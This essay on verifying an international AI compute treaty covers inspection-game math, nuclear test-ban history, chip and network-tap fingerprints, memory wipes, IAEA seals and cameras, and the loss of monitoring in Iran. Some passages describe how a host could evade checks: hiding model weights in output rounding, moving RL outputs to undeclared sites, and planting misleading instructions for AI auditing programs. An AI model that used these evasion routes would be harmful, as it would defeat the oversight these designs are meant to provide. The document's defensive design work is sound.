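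The inspectorate benefits from binding itself to a visit rate in advance. Without that commitment, it has no reason to pay for a visit when it expects the host to comply. The host can foresee this, so the threat of inspection would no longer deter it from cheating. This is a reason to write the visit rate into a compute treaty and fund the visits several years ahead. Otherwise a government might cut them after a few uneventful years or when relations improve. Both sides would also need a way to confirm that the random draw for visits was fair.

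Later models allow for inspections that give wrong results. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing, in which the inspectorate decides how large a discrepancy counts as a violation. With a stricter test, the inspectorate catches more cheating but also accuses more honest hosts. At a false alarm rate of 1% per visit, a host that complies all year has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm from 12 visits and an 86% chance from 196. An inspectorate that often raises false alarms will probably become reluctant to punish hosts when an alarm occurs, which will reduce the expected loss that deters cheaters. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) found that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure can still lead the host to comply when false alarms are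 possible.

### Where the assumptions are weak

These games assume that both sides know what a violation is worth, but real inspectorates do not. Avenhaus and Krieger report that practitioners had never estimated the gains and losses the theory requires, and that the European nuclear authority Euratom and the IAEA had used a simpler rule. For stores of used reactor fuel, the two agencies set the number of unannounced visits in a country at the minimum that gave every site at least a 20% chance of receiving one in a year, in addition to regular inspections. Germany had 16 such sites, so the rule required four visits a year. The agencies did not justify the 20% figure in their agreement. If unannounced visits were the only safeguard and always detected violations, a 20% chance of a visit would deter an operator only if it stood to lose more than four times as much from exposure as it stood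 to gain from a violation.

The gain would be even harder to estimate for AI. An article in War on the Rocks raises the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this might accept almost any penalty, and then no realistic number of random visits would deter it. The loss is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the other parties would impose sanctions or resume their own training.

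Von Stengel drops the assumption of a single violation and lets the host violate repeatedly until inspectors catch it. The host keeps its earlier gains even then. The best visiting probabilities are the same however many violations the host plans, so the inspectorate doesn't need to know how many it has missed. But the inspectorate can lose much more when the host violates repeatedly. With three visits in 12 months, a host that violates as often as it can expects a net gain worth about 1.7 undetected violations, compared with 0.55 if it plans only one.

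Von Stengel also proves that this result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to its reward. That condition may not hold for a training run spread over several months. The unfinished model could be worth little to the host until the final month, while the other parties might punish the attempt just as severely if they caught it in the first. The best visiting probabilities could then depend on how far the run had progressed, which the inspectorate wouldn't know.

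The least realistic of the three assumptions is that inspectors always recognize a forbidden run when they arrive during one. If they recognize it only half the time, 12 random visits a year have a 38% chance of catching a 29-day run, instead of 62%, and about a 5% chance of catching a three-day run. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, two extra visits that each miss half of all violations lead to the same average detection delay as one extra visit that misses none, six months. An inspectorate with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend it on instruments and records than on more visits.

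These figures also assume that each visit's chance of success is independent of the others. If the host can pause a run whenever a team reaches the gate, or has a disguise that fools every team, the tenth visit will fail for the same reason as the first. The probabilities for random visits are therefore best read as upper limits.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued about the number of inspections before, and they bargained over it rather than using game theory. From the late 1950s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western side wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors. The Soviet side suspected the West of wanting to spy. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three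 inspections, against an American suggestion of 20. In November 1961 it withdrew that offer, complaining of "NATO spies".

The American negotiator Arthur Dean tried to tie the number of inspections to the number of unidentified events. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), a letter that the State Department has published, explains that the United States wanted one inspection for every five such events. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 a year in their country, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists counted more, and Dean's proposal capped inspections at 20, for 100 events. He had already told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Kuznetsov, that better detection research might reduce the number to between eight and ten. Kuznetsov replied that his government would never agree to so many. He later claimed that Dean had offered three, which Dean denied.

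Dean also made an argument similar to Dresher's. He told Kuznetsov that with only two or three inspections a year there would "really only be one", because the United States could never risk having none left. His ratio of one in five is the same 20% that the nuclear agencies chose decades later for fuel stores, and he doesn't explain in his letter how he arrived at it either.

By February 1963, the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. If the Soviet count of 60 events was right and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have a 5% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven would have a 12% chance. For a series of five tests, the chances of reaching at least one site would be 23% and 47%. Inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors first. The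 difference between three and seven inspections mattered for a long test program, but neither would have given much assurance about a single explosion.

The War on the Rocks article describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept, rather than technical findings. This seems right, although the American figure began with a count of earthquakes. Even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Opinion outside the government was also divided. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few.

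The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. In July 1963, they gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and agreed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections.

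## Preserving evidence of past training for later inspection

Inspectors can't count on arriving during a three-day training run unless they visit about every other day. But if the run leaves evidence that lasts until the next visit, monthly visits might be enough to detect it, though not to stop it. So how far visits can replace continuous monitoring depends largely on what evidence a run leaves and who can destroy it.

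### What survives a training run

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model and partial results in the chips' working memory | Until other work overwrites them or the power goes off | The host |
| Saved copies of the half-trained model, and activity logs | Until somebody deletes them | The host |
| Electricity bills, equipment orders and door records | Often years | Mostly the host, though foreign suppliers keep copies of some orders |
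| The finished model | As long as one copy survives | The host |
| What employees remember | Years | The employees, though the host can threaten or coach them |

Saved copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, are probably the best evidence of past training. Developers make them throughout a long run so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware failure, and a series of checkpoints shows how the model changed. However, the host can delete them in minutes. Utility bills are harder to alter, but the utility company is usually subject to the host's law too, and inspectors can learn little from a monthly total about what the chips were computing. The finished model could be damning if inspectors found it, but they couldn't tell from the file how much computing went into it. Employees may remember that a run took place, but they are unlikely to remember its size in FLOP.

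The host can therefore destroy most of the precise evidence, leaving mainly vague evidence behind. A treaty can change this by requiring the host to give the inspectorate a *commitment*, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of a record, when the record is made. The fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short number calculated from the data. Nobody can recover the data from the hash, but if the host later alters a single character of the record, the hash no longer matches.

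A commitment shows only that a record hasn't changed. If an operator writes a false log on Monday and commits to it that evening, the log will still match the commitment on Friday. The fingerprints therefore need to come from equipment that monitors what the chips are doing, which could be the chips themselves or taps on the network.

### Fingerprints made by the chips

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that each chip occasionally log a fingerprint of the *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) held in its memory. Inspectors would later read the logs of a random sample of chips. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to supply a training record that explained how those weights were produced.

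Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors need to sample for a given logging rate and probability of detection. Suppose a host has *C* chips and uses *k* of them for a forbidden run lasting *d* days. Each chip logs *r* fingerprints a day on average, at times the host can't predict, and inspectors sample *s* chips. A simplified version of the relation is:

chance of detection = 1 − [1 − (*k* ÷ *C*) × (1 − e^(−*rd*))]^*s*

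The fraction *k* ÷ *C* is the chance that a sampled chip took part in the run, and 1 − e^(−*rd*) is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one fingerprint during the run. The table applies the formula to two ways of reaching 10²⁴ FLOP at the 100,000-chip example site.

| Average time between a chip's fingerprints | Chips to sample for a 95% chance if the whole site runs for 7 hours | Chips to sample if 1,000 chips run for 29 days |
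|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11 | 298 |
| 10 days | 104 | 316 |
| 30 days | 311 | 483 |

Even if each chip logged only one fingerprint a month, a sample of about 500 chips would probably catch either run. Inspectors could come the next day or five months later, as long as the chips kept their logs. Without such logs, the seven-hour run was the clearest case for continuous monitoring.

The scheme has two serious weaknesses. First, inspectors must trust the chips' logs, although the host owns the chips and may also have made them. Second, Shavit leaves open how to prove that a training record is genuine. Inspectors could re-run parts of the record to see whether they led to the logged weights, but a host might train a forbidden model and then construct a shorter, innocent-looking history that ends in the same weights.

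### Fingerprints made by network taps

The network taps in Cankaya's design don't depend on the host's chips for accurate logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a tap would work.

The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and sends the inspectorate a hash of each group. An optical splitter gives the host the same hashes, so the host can recalculate them from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets. The tap doesn't timestamp the hashes, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

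The groups can be neither too small nor too large. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, a rival could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes and use them to read the host's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about ten tokens per hash would prevent this. Very large groups are hard to check because auditors have to recompute everything behind a hash. If the host made one hash a month, auditors would have to recompute a month's work for a single check.

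The inspectorate keeps the hashes, while the host must keep the traffic and an index of which answers each hash covers. For example, if each hash covers a group of 150 packets with one token each, and two answers contain 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The host must be able to find both answers when an auditor asks about that hash. In Cankaya's draft, the host can also give the inspectorate a *manifest* of general labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", so that auditors can choose which kinds of traffic to check.

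Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips answering customers' questions at full speed would send out 1,260 petabytes of traffic in a year. Storing it would take about 45,000 large hard drives, which cost €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The volume estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper. But the price covers only the drives, not backup copies or the servers to run them.

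In a challenge, an auditor picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a small group of isolated computers inside the data center. The host supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the work. At least three sets of computers receive the same material, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party.

Each set of computers first checks that the traffic matches the hash and the manifest, then repeats the calculation that supposedly produced it. The inspectorate can use a fast commercial AI chip for the heavy computation even if it doesn't trust that chip. A simpler, trusted computer gives the chip the inputs but not the output the host claimed, so the chip can't fake a match.

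The computers release a result only if they all agree, and both sides see it. If the work complied with the treaty, the result might contain only the hashes that the auditor asked about. Otherwise, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious traffic.

A check can fail in several ways. If the host can't produce traffic that matches the hash, it fails the challenge. If the traffic matches but repeating the calculation gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work, or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers disagree, they release nothing. A device could cause such a disagreement deliberately, as a way for a spy to signal one bit of information. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate and how to investigate failures.

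### What a random sample can prove

As with samples of chips, the number of checks auditors need depends mainly on how small a violation they want to find. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false.

That may not be enough to catch a stolen or forbidden model being sent out of the site. If the host disguised a one-terabyte model as ordinary answers, with 17 bits hidden in each token, the model would fill about 470 billion tokens. At full speed, the site sends out that many in 40 minutes. This is 0.0075% of a year's output, so 3,200 checks spread over the year would have about a 21% chance of finding any of those tokens. A 95% chance would take about 40,000 checks a year, or 110 a day. That should be manageable, since Cankaya expects automated audits to screen millions of workloads a day.

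Auditors must repeat the host's calculations exactly to detect messages hidden in a model's output. Computers round as they add, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, which occasionally change a word. If auditors allow for such differences, the host can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host could hide about 0.1 bits per token even with careful checks. At a site with 200,000 chips, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

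The remedy is to log everything that affects the rounding, including the chip type, the software versions and how the host divided the work among chips. Most of this seldom changes while a model is serving customers, but the number of requests that a chip processes together does, so the host would have to record it each time as a single integer. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes results exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed, so the rounding looks more like an engineering problem than a fundamental obstacle.

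A boundary tap records little of a forbidden run that sends nothing out, so Cankaya and colleagues rely on accounting. If the host can show that declared work kept its chips busy, it had no capacity left for a secret run. But the host has to account for nearly all of a large site's capacity, because even a small unexplained share can be enough for a forbidden run. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on the network between the chips to collect more direct evidence.

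Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Was it training?

Repeating a calculation shows that a particular program turned particular inputs into particular outputs. Auditors still have to decide whether the program was training a model, and no one has a reliable general method for this. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a test that classifies every possible program correctly. A treaty must therefore either restrict which programs the host may run or accept some mistakes.

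The most practical restriction is a list of approved models. Auditors then have the much easier task of checking whether an approved model, with unchanged weights, produced a given answer. Cankaya considers this check unambiguous. Input size can also help distinguish training from ordinary use. A model can produce an ordinary answer from its fixed weights and a few megabytes of text, but a training step for a leading model also requires the results of the previous step, which can take up 10 to 20 terabytes. Limiting the data each calculation may use could rule out most ordinary training, although a host might find ways to train in smaller pieces.

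A host could use reinforcement learning to get around the list of approved models. An approved model could generate millions of attempts at a task on the monitored chips, and every one would pass the check as ordinary inference. The host could then send the attempts to an undeclared site and use them to train a better model there. To catch this, auditors would need to look at what the attempts were for. Cankaya suggests that AI programs could read the records inside the isolated computers and report only a verdict. A host could write misleading instructions for the programs into the records, and nobody yet knows how well the programs would resist them.

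### Clearing the memory

A host could keep a half-trained model inside the racks between audits, where a boundary tap would never record it. Inspectors could counter this by requiring a *memory wipe*, which erases everything and lets the host reload only approved models.

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes how to check that a wipe is complete. The inspectorate sends the host's machine enough random numbers to fill its memory, then asks for them back. The machine can return them only if it has stored them all, which leaves no room for anything else. The inspectorate must also time the replies, because the machine could otherwise fetch the numbers from another server. Cankaya estimates that this would delay a reply by one or two millionths of a second. As far as he knows, nobody has yet demonstrated a device that can detect this delay over the network.

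Amodo tried the method on a tray of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo wants a wipe to take minutes, but its first results suggest that completely wiping a full rack would take about 24 hours. Most of that time is spent on the solid-state drives; the faster working memory takes less than an hour. The wipe would also miss roughly 110 terabytes of spare storage on the rack's drives, which a host could reach by rewriting the drives' control software. That is enough space for 275 copies of a model with 400 billion parameters at one byte each.

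A 24-hour wipe every week would take up about 14% of the host's computing time. Moving the drives out of the racks would avoid most of the delay and nearly all of the leftover storage, if the host could load approved models quickly enough from elsewhere. A wipe also destroys any evidence in the memory, so inspectors should first have the host commit to the memory's contents.

### How long to keep the records

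None of the designs sets a fixed period for keeping evidence. Shavit proposes that developers keep training records until inspectors have checked them, and Cankaya and colleagues propose that the host keep its network traffic for as long as the agreement requires. Ordinary security rules are a poor guide. Until May 2026, a US government memorandum asked even federal civilian agencies at its highest level of logging to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours.

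If auditors check the records only during visits, the records must outlast the gap between visits, which can be long when the dates are random. If a random draw each day decides whether auditors visit, and visits average 12 a year, about one gap in 20 lasts more than 90 days and one in 100 more than 138 days. A 90-day limit would let some records expire before auditors could ask for them. Cankaya points out that auditors can recheck old records with better software, so a host that disguises a violation today has to evade detection by future software as well, which is a reason to keep records much longer.

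Extending the storage period from one year to two doubles the number of drives the host needs and leaves more customer conversations that could be stolen. Honest hosts are also more likely to lose records over a longer period. If broken drives destroyed 0.1% of the stored traffic, 3,200 random challenges would hit about three missing records, and each would look like a violation. The host should therefore keep a second copy.

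A reasonable starting point would be to keep the traffic for two years and the hashes for the life of the treaty. The hashes take up little space if each covers many packets. If a former employee came forward with an exact copy of some of the traffic years after the host had legally deleted it, the inspectorate could check the copy against the hashes to confirm that it was real.

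## Using seals between inspector visits

Recorded network traffic is good evidence of what the chips computed, provided that nobody has moved the chips or rearranged the cables around the taps. Instead of checking the chips and cables by hand on every visit, inspectors can save time by sealing the racks, cable ducts and instrument cabinets and looking for signs of opening. A *seal* shows whether anyone has opened a door, rack or cable since the last check, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

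An intact seal on a rack is evidence only that nobody has opened the rack since an inspector closed it. Inspectors have to count the chips before they apply the seal, because it can't show what was inside at the time. It also can't show what the chips are computing, so an operator could use the rack for a forbidden training run for a year without breaking the seal.

An intact seal shows that a rack stayed closed only if the rack itself is also intact. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) treats the seal, the container and the wire or other fastening as one system, and inspectors have to examine all three. On some nuclear containers, they scan the surface with a laser and compare its pits and dents with an earlier image to confirm that the container is the same one and still whole. Ordinary server racks are poorly suited to sealing because manufacturers design them for airflow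 and easy access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design.

### The life of a seal

A seal needs an identity that is hard to copy. A printed number isn't enough, as the alleged chip smugglers showed when they put serial-number stickers on replica servers. The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap no larger than a coin. Random scratches and smears of solder on the inside make each one unique.

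According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, an inspector attaches a seal by running its wire around the item and snapping the cap shut over the ends. At a data center, the inspector would also record the rack, the time and the serial numbers of the chips inside, because a seal is little use without a record of what it closed. On a later visit, perhaps years afterward, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare its markings with the image taken at installation. Each seal works only once, so the inspector has to fit a new one if the item is to stay sealed.

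Sending seals to Vienna for checking would be too slow for many compute violations. If 2,000 chips left the example site, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere in about two weeks, and the laboratory check might take much of that time. Enders, Baird and colleagues explain in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (2021) that checking seals in the field could give faster results and might save money. The IAEA had to balance cost, security and ease of use when replacing a seal its inspectors had relied on for over 50 years. By mid-2025, a passive seal that inspectors can check on site was gradually replacing the old one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

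### Passive and electronic seals

A *passive seal* has no power supply and keeps no record of events. An inspector who finds it broken knows only that someone opened the item or the seal broke by accident since the last check. An *electronic seal* records each opening and can report it. The table compares four types of seal from the IAEA's 2011 manual and lists possible uses for each in a data center.

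| Seal | Security feature | Where inspectors check it | What they learn | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Random marks inside the cap | Headquarters, after removal | Whether someone opened it | Cable ducts and stores of spare chips |
| Passive fiber-optic | Random pattern of fiber ends | On site | Whether someone opened it | Cabinets for taps and meters |
| Adhesive | Material that deforms if someone peels it off and reattaches it | On site | Whether someone peeled it off | Closing a counted hall overnight during an inspection |
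| Electronic | Secret keys in its memory | On site or remotely | Date, time and length of each opening | Racks that technicians open often |

The manual's main electronic seal sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fiber about eight times a second. If the loop opens, the seal records when it opened and for how long. The fiber can be more than a kilometer long, so one loop could run through every door in a row of racks, though the record then wouldn't show which door had opened. The main batteries last two years. By mid-2025, a newer model had begun to replace this seal and was in use at eight facilities in four countries.

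An electronic seal speeds up detection only if it sends reports between visits. If it stores its record until the next visit, inspectors can learn when the seal was opened, but they find out no sooner than they would with a metal cap seal. The IAEA collects status messages every night from instruments connected to its headquarters, so it can notice within about a day that a seal has stopped reporting. The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other unattended systems were each more than 99.9% reliable in the year to June 2025, but that figure measures breakdowns and is weak evidence about tampering.

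The IAEA has independent specialists assess every authorized sealing system so that it can correct weaknesses. Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* reports a known vulnerability in certain optical seals. Inspectors should therefore treat an intact seal as good evidence, but not proof, that no tampering has occurred.

Seals change what inspectors do on a visit more than how often they must visit. A chip count reveals missing chips only while they are away, but a broken seal stays broken after they return. However, if inspectors need to know within two weeks that 2,000 chips have left, they still have to check passive seals every two weeks. Reporting seals can remove that requirement, and the inspectorate can then schedule visits around maintenance and random checks of the seals themselves.

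The host may still prefer passive seals, because it can cut open a spare metal cap and see that nothing is inside, whereas an electronic seal is a small computer that a rival has attached to the host's racks.

### Putting a camera on the same route

Nuclear inspectors use the term *containment and surveillance* for the combination of seals and cameras. Suppose a data hall has a freight door that the host rarely needs. A seal on the door shows whether it has been opened, and a camera facing the door shows what went through. If each has a 10% chance of missing a removal, and the failures are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time.

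The seal and camera are hard to make independent. If they share a power supply, one fault can disable both. The camera also depends on the seal if it takes pictures only after the seal signals an opening, an arrangement that saves storage and protects the host's privacy. If the seal fails to detect an opening, the camera won't record it, so the camera adds almost nothing to the chance of detection. The camera should therefore also take pictures at regular intervals. The IAEA sets the interval so that a camera captures at least two images of any item being moved, enough to show its direction. If removing a server takes ten minutes, the camera must take a picture at least every five minutes.

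Where nuclear material is difficult to reach, the IAEA often covers each plausible removal route with two devices that no single fault or kind of tampering can disable together. The two can be a seal and a camera, or two different types of seal. For example, the agency typically uses its passive fiber-optic seals alongside metal cap seals.

Cameras work best where little happens, such as in storage ponds for used reactor fuel. In a busy data hall, dozens of legitimate repairs look much like the removal of a chip. Software can review some of the footage. By mid-2025, the IAEA had authorized deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada, where it substantially reduced the time inspectors spent reviewing footage.

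### Why more seals may not help

Suppose a violation requires the host to open five seals, each opening has a 0.5 probability of escaping notice, and inspectors check all five. If the failures are independent, the chance that inspectors notice at least one is:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Five mediocre seals therefore make a good system only if they fail independently. If all five are the same model and a single weakness determines whether opening them goes undetected, the chance of detection is 50%, and adding more seals of that model does not raise it.

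Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the host knows of a weakness common to all five seals, and that the seals otherwise fail independently. If each opening still has a 50% chance overall of escaping detection, the chance of detection is about 79%. Adding more seals of the same model could never raise it above 80%, so the inspectorate would do better to replace some of the seals with another type or point a camera at the same door.

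The 97% also applies only if inspectors look at every seal. If they instead check a random 10% each month, the chance of noticing the violation on the first visit falls to 23%. It rises to 89% after 12 visits if the inspectors draw a new sample each time and the evidence lasts. That might be acceptable for proving a violation later, but it is far too slow for stopping a training run. Inspectors should check the seals on the most important routes at every visit and sample the rest.

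### Fifty broken seals a year

The example site would have 3,125 racks if each held four servers of eight chips. Sealing the racks, ducts, doors and instrument cabinets could easily take 5,000 seals. In 2021, the IAEA verified just over 17,000 passive seals worldwide.

If 1% of the 5,000 seals break by accident each year, because a technician catches a wire with a trolley or a fastening wears out, inspectors will find:

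5,000 × 0.01 = 50 unexplained breaks a year

That is about four broken seals per monthly visit at a site whose operator has done nothing wrong. The yearly total would usually fall between 36 and 64 by chance alone, so five extra breaks from a real violation would not stand out in the count. They might stand out by their pattern, since five broken seals on neighboring racks in one week are much more suspicious than five scattered through the year. To see such a pattern, inspectors need to know when each seal was broken, which an electronic seal records.

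The treaty needs a routine response to broken seals that doesn't amount to an accusation every time. At a minimum, inspectors would recount the chips behind the seal. For 50 racks, that means opening 200 servers a year, which would take a pair of inspectors about 33 hours at ten minutes per server. Sealing whole halls instead of racks would reduce the number of accidental breaks, but each break would then require recounting thousands of chips.

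If the treaty requires a hall to stand idle, the inspectorate could replace the rack seals with a *laser curtain*, which detects anyone entering a defined area. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four countries as an alternative to sealing each container of nuclear material separately. In a working hall, a curtain would report an intrusion whenever a technician entered.

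### Racks that technicians open often

Frequent maintenance is the main obstacle to sealing a working data center. Suppose technicians open each rack four times a year, at random times, to replace chips, cables or power supplies. The example site would then have 12,500 legitimate openings a year, or 34 a day. If only inspectors could apply new seals, and they visited once a month, about 28% of the racks, holding some 28,000 chips, would be without a valid seal by the end of the month.

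Sweden's planned repository for used nuclear fuel poses a similar problem. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, someone would seal transport casks at one plant and remove the seals at the repository about once a day for decades. IAEA practice allows operators to apply seals or remove them, but not both, so inspectors would have to be present constantly at one end or the other. The paper therefore discusses seals that an operator could apply, check and remove with the IAEA's approval. A data center would need similar seals, but the task is harder because the same technician might open and close the same rack within an hour. Inspectors could at least reopen a rack later, which they can't do with a canister once it is underground.

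A workable routine with electronic seals would start with the host filing a work order in a secure mailbox before a technician opened the rack. The seal would record the opening and closing, a camera would film the work, and the host would declare afterward which parts it had changed. Software could compare these records and flag openings without a work order, or jobs that took longer than expected, such as a three-hour cable replacement.

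Inspectors could also use this record to choose which racks to recount. In two weeks, technicians would open racks about 480 times. Suppose the host used 63 of those openings to remove 2,000 chips under cover of ordinary repairs. Inspectors who recounted a random selection of the opened racks would need just over 20 recounts for a 95% chance of finding one with missing chips. Without the record, they would have to sample from all 3,125 racks and recount about 150. The smaller sample is enough only if the seals recorded every opening, so inspectors should also recount a few racks with no recorded opening.

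Another option is to seal the server cases and leave the rack doors unsealed. Technicians could then replace cables without breaking a seal. At the chip replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, they would open at most 450 of the 12,500 cases a year to replace chips. But accidental breaks would rise to 125 a year at the same 1% rate. Someone could also remove a whole server from the building without breaking its seal, so this option relies heavily on the log at the doors.

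Some operators may install stronger enclosures for their own reasons. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, calls for shielded rack enclosures around the most sensitive systems and would require people in the most secure areas to work in pairs. The enclosures might be easier to seal than ordinary racks, if their designers allowed for it. Working in pairs would do less for a treaty. Two employees can watch each other for their employer, but that offers little protection if the host that employs them both orders the violation.

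## Handling a monitoring outage and restoring continuity of knowledge

Some of the seals, cameras and taps at a data center will eventually stop working, even if nobody tampers with them. A device that works 99.9% of the time, roughly the reliability the IAEA reports for its unattended equipment, is down for almost nine hours a year. The example site with 100,000 chips needs only seven hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the parties have to agree in advance what to do when monitoring fails.

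### Why a gap outlasts the fault

Inspectors have continuity of knowledge as long as they can trust the record showing that a fact they verified themselves, such as the number of chips in a hall, is still true. A camera feed with no gaps does not provide continuity if someone has replaced it with last week's footage.

Inspectors may be tracking a stock, such as the uranium in a store, or an activity, such as a workshop's production of centrifuges. After an outage, they can count a stock again if they can find all of it, but they can't go back and watch an activity they missed.

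After a camera outage, inspectors need to count the chips again, because the restored feed doesn't show whether any were moved during the gap. If the camera over a loading dock fails on Friday evening and works again on Monday morning, it shows the same closed door whether or not trucks came on Saturday. Even with a new count, inspectors won't know what the chips were used for over the weekend.

### What the IAEA lost in Iran

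Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries, the IAEA continuously monitored the equipment that made key parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later and had abandoned all of them by February 23, 2021.

At first, Iran let the cameras keep filming but withheld the recordings, which it promised to hand over only on certain conditions, according to Israel Hayom's *IAEA blasts Iran for undermining efforts to monitor nuclear program* (2021). The IAEA could no longer detect a violation promptly, but it could still have reconstructed what the cameras saw if Iran had later handed over complete recordings. However, the memory cards were due to fill up, as Rappler reported. In September 2021, Iran agreed to let inspectors replace them, and the two sides planned to keep the storage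 media under both their seals, according to the IAEA (2021).

Iran did not allow this servicing at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, which it said the agreement didn't cover (Murphy, *Iran Fails to Fully Honour Agreement on Monitoring Equipment, IAEA Says*, 2021). An apparent sabotage attack in June had destroyed one of the workshop's four cameras, and Iran had then removed them all. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, a second was badly damaged and the other two looked intact (Bloomberg, 2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran said the attack had destroyed the camera's memory (Press TV, *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack*, 2021), but the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, doubted that the footage was gone.

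Any surviving recordings from the other cameras could have helped the IAEA reconstruct the time before the attack, but not the months after Iran took the cameras down. The IAEA asked Iran not to resume making centrifuge parts there until new cameras were in place. In November, the IAEA still could not install them and warned that this was seriously affecting its ability to restore continuity of knowledge (Euronews, 2021). Business Recorder reported that Iran agreed to new cameras in mid-December, six months after the attack. The agreement did not resolve the question of the missing footage.

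In June 2022, Iran removed all the equipment that the IAEA had installed to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency could no longer track the production and stocks of centrifuges, two of their main parts, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate. The agency concluded that it would never be able to restore this knowledge. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and knew that more than 20,000 centrifuges were installed there. But Iran could have made more and stored them elsewhere, and the inspectors had no production record to show how many.

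The IAEA kept better track of the enriched uranium until Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025. The United States joined the attacks on June 22, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. Iran then suspended cooperation by law. The IAEA used earlier inspections, Iranian declarations and the plants' operating records to estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The estimate was good enough for its purpose because those 8 kilograms contained less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, which is a fifth of a significant quantity.

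The estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile applies only to June 13, 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) acknowledges that the agency can't provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. At the end of July 2025, the IAEA told Iran that verification was already overdue under the one-month timeliness goal, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

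Some of this knowledge may be recoverable. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, points out in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the agency has an accurate count of the tagged uranium cylinders from shortly before the attacks. The uranium enriched to 60% fits in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a meter long. If Iran produced every cylinder intact, inspectors could check the tags and measure the contents. But the strikes may have scattered some of the uranium, and inspectors would have to search through rubble that may contain unexploded bombs. They might never know whether a missing kilogram was lost in the explosions or taken afterward.

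The IAEA had no continuity of knowledge to restore at Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan, because it had never inspected the plant. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned its first inspection for the next day, when the attacks began. In November 2026, the agency still had not inspected the plant and was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

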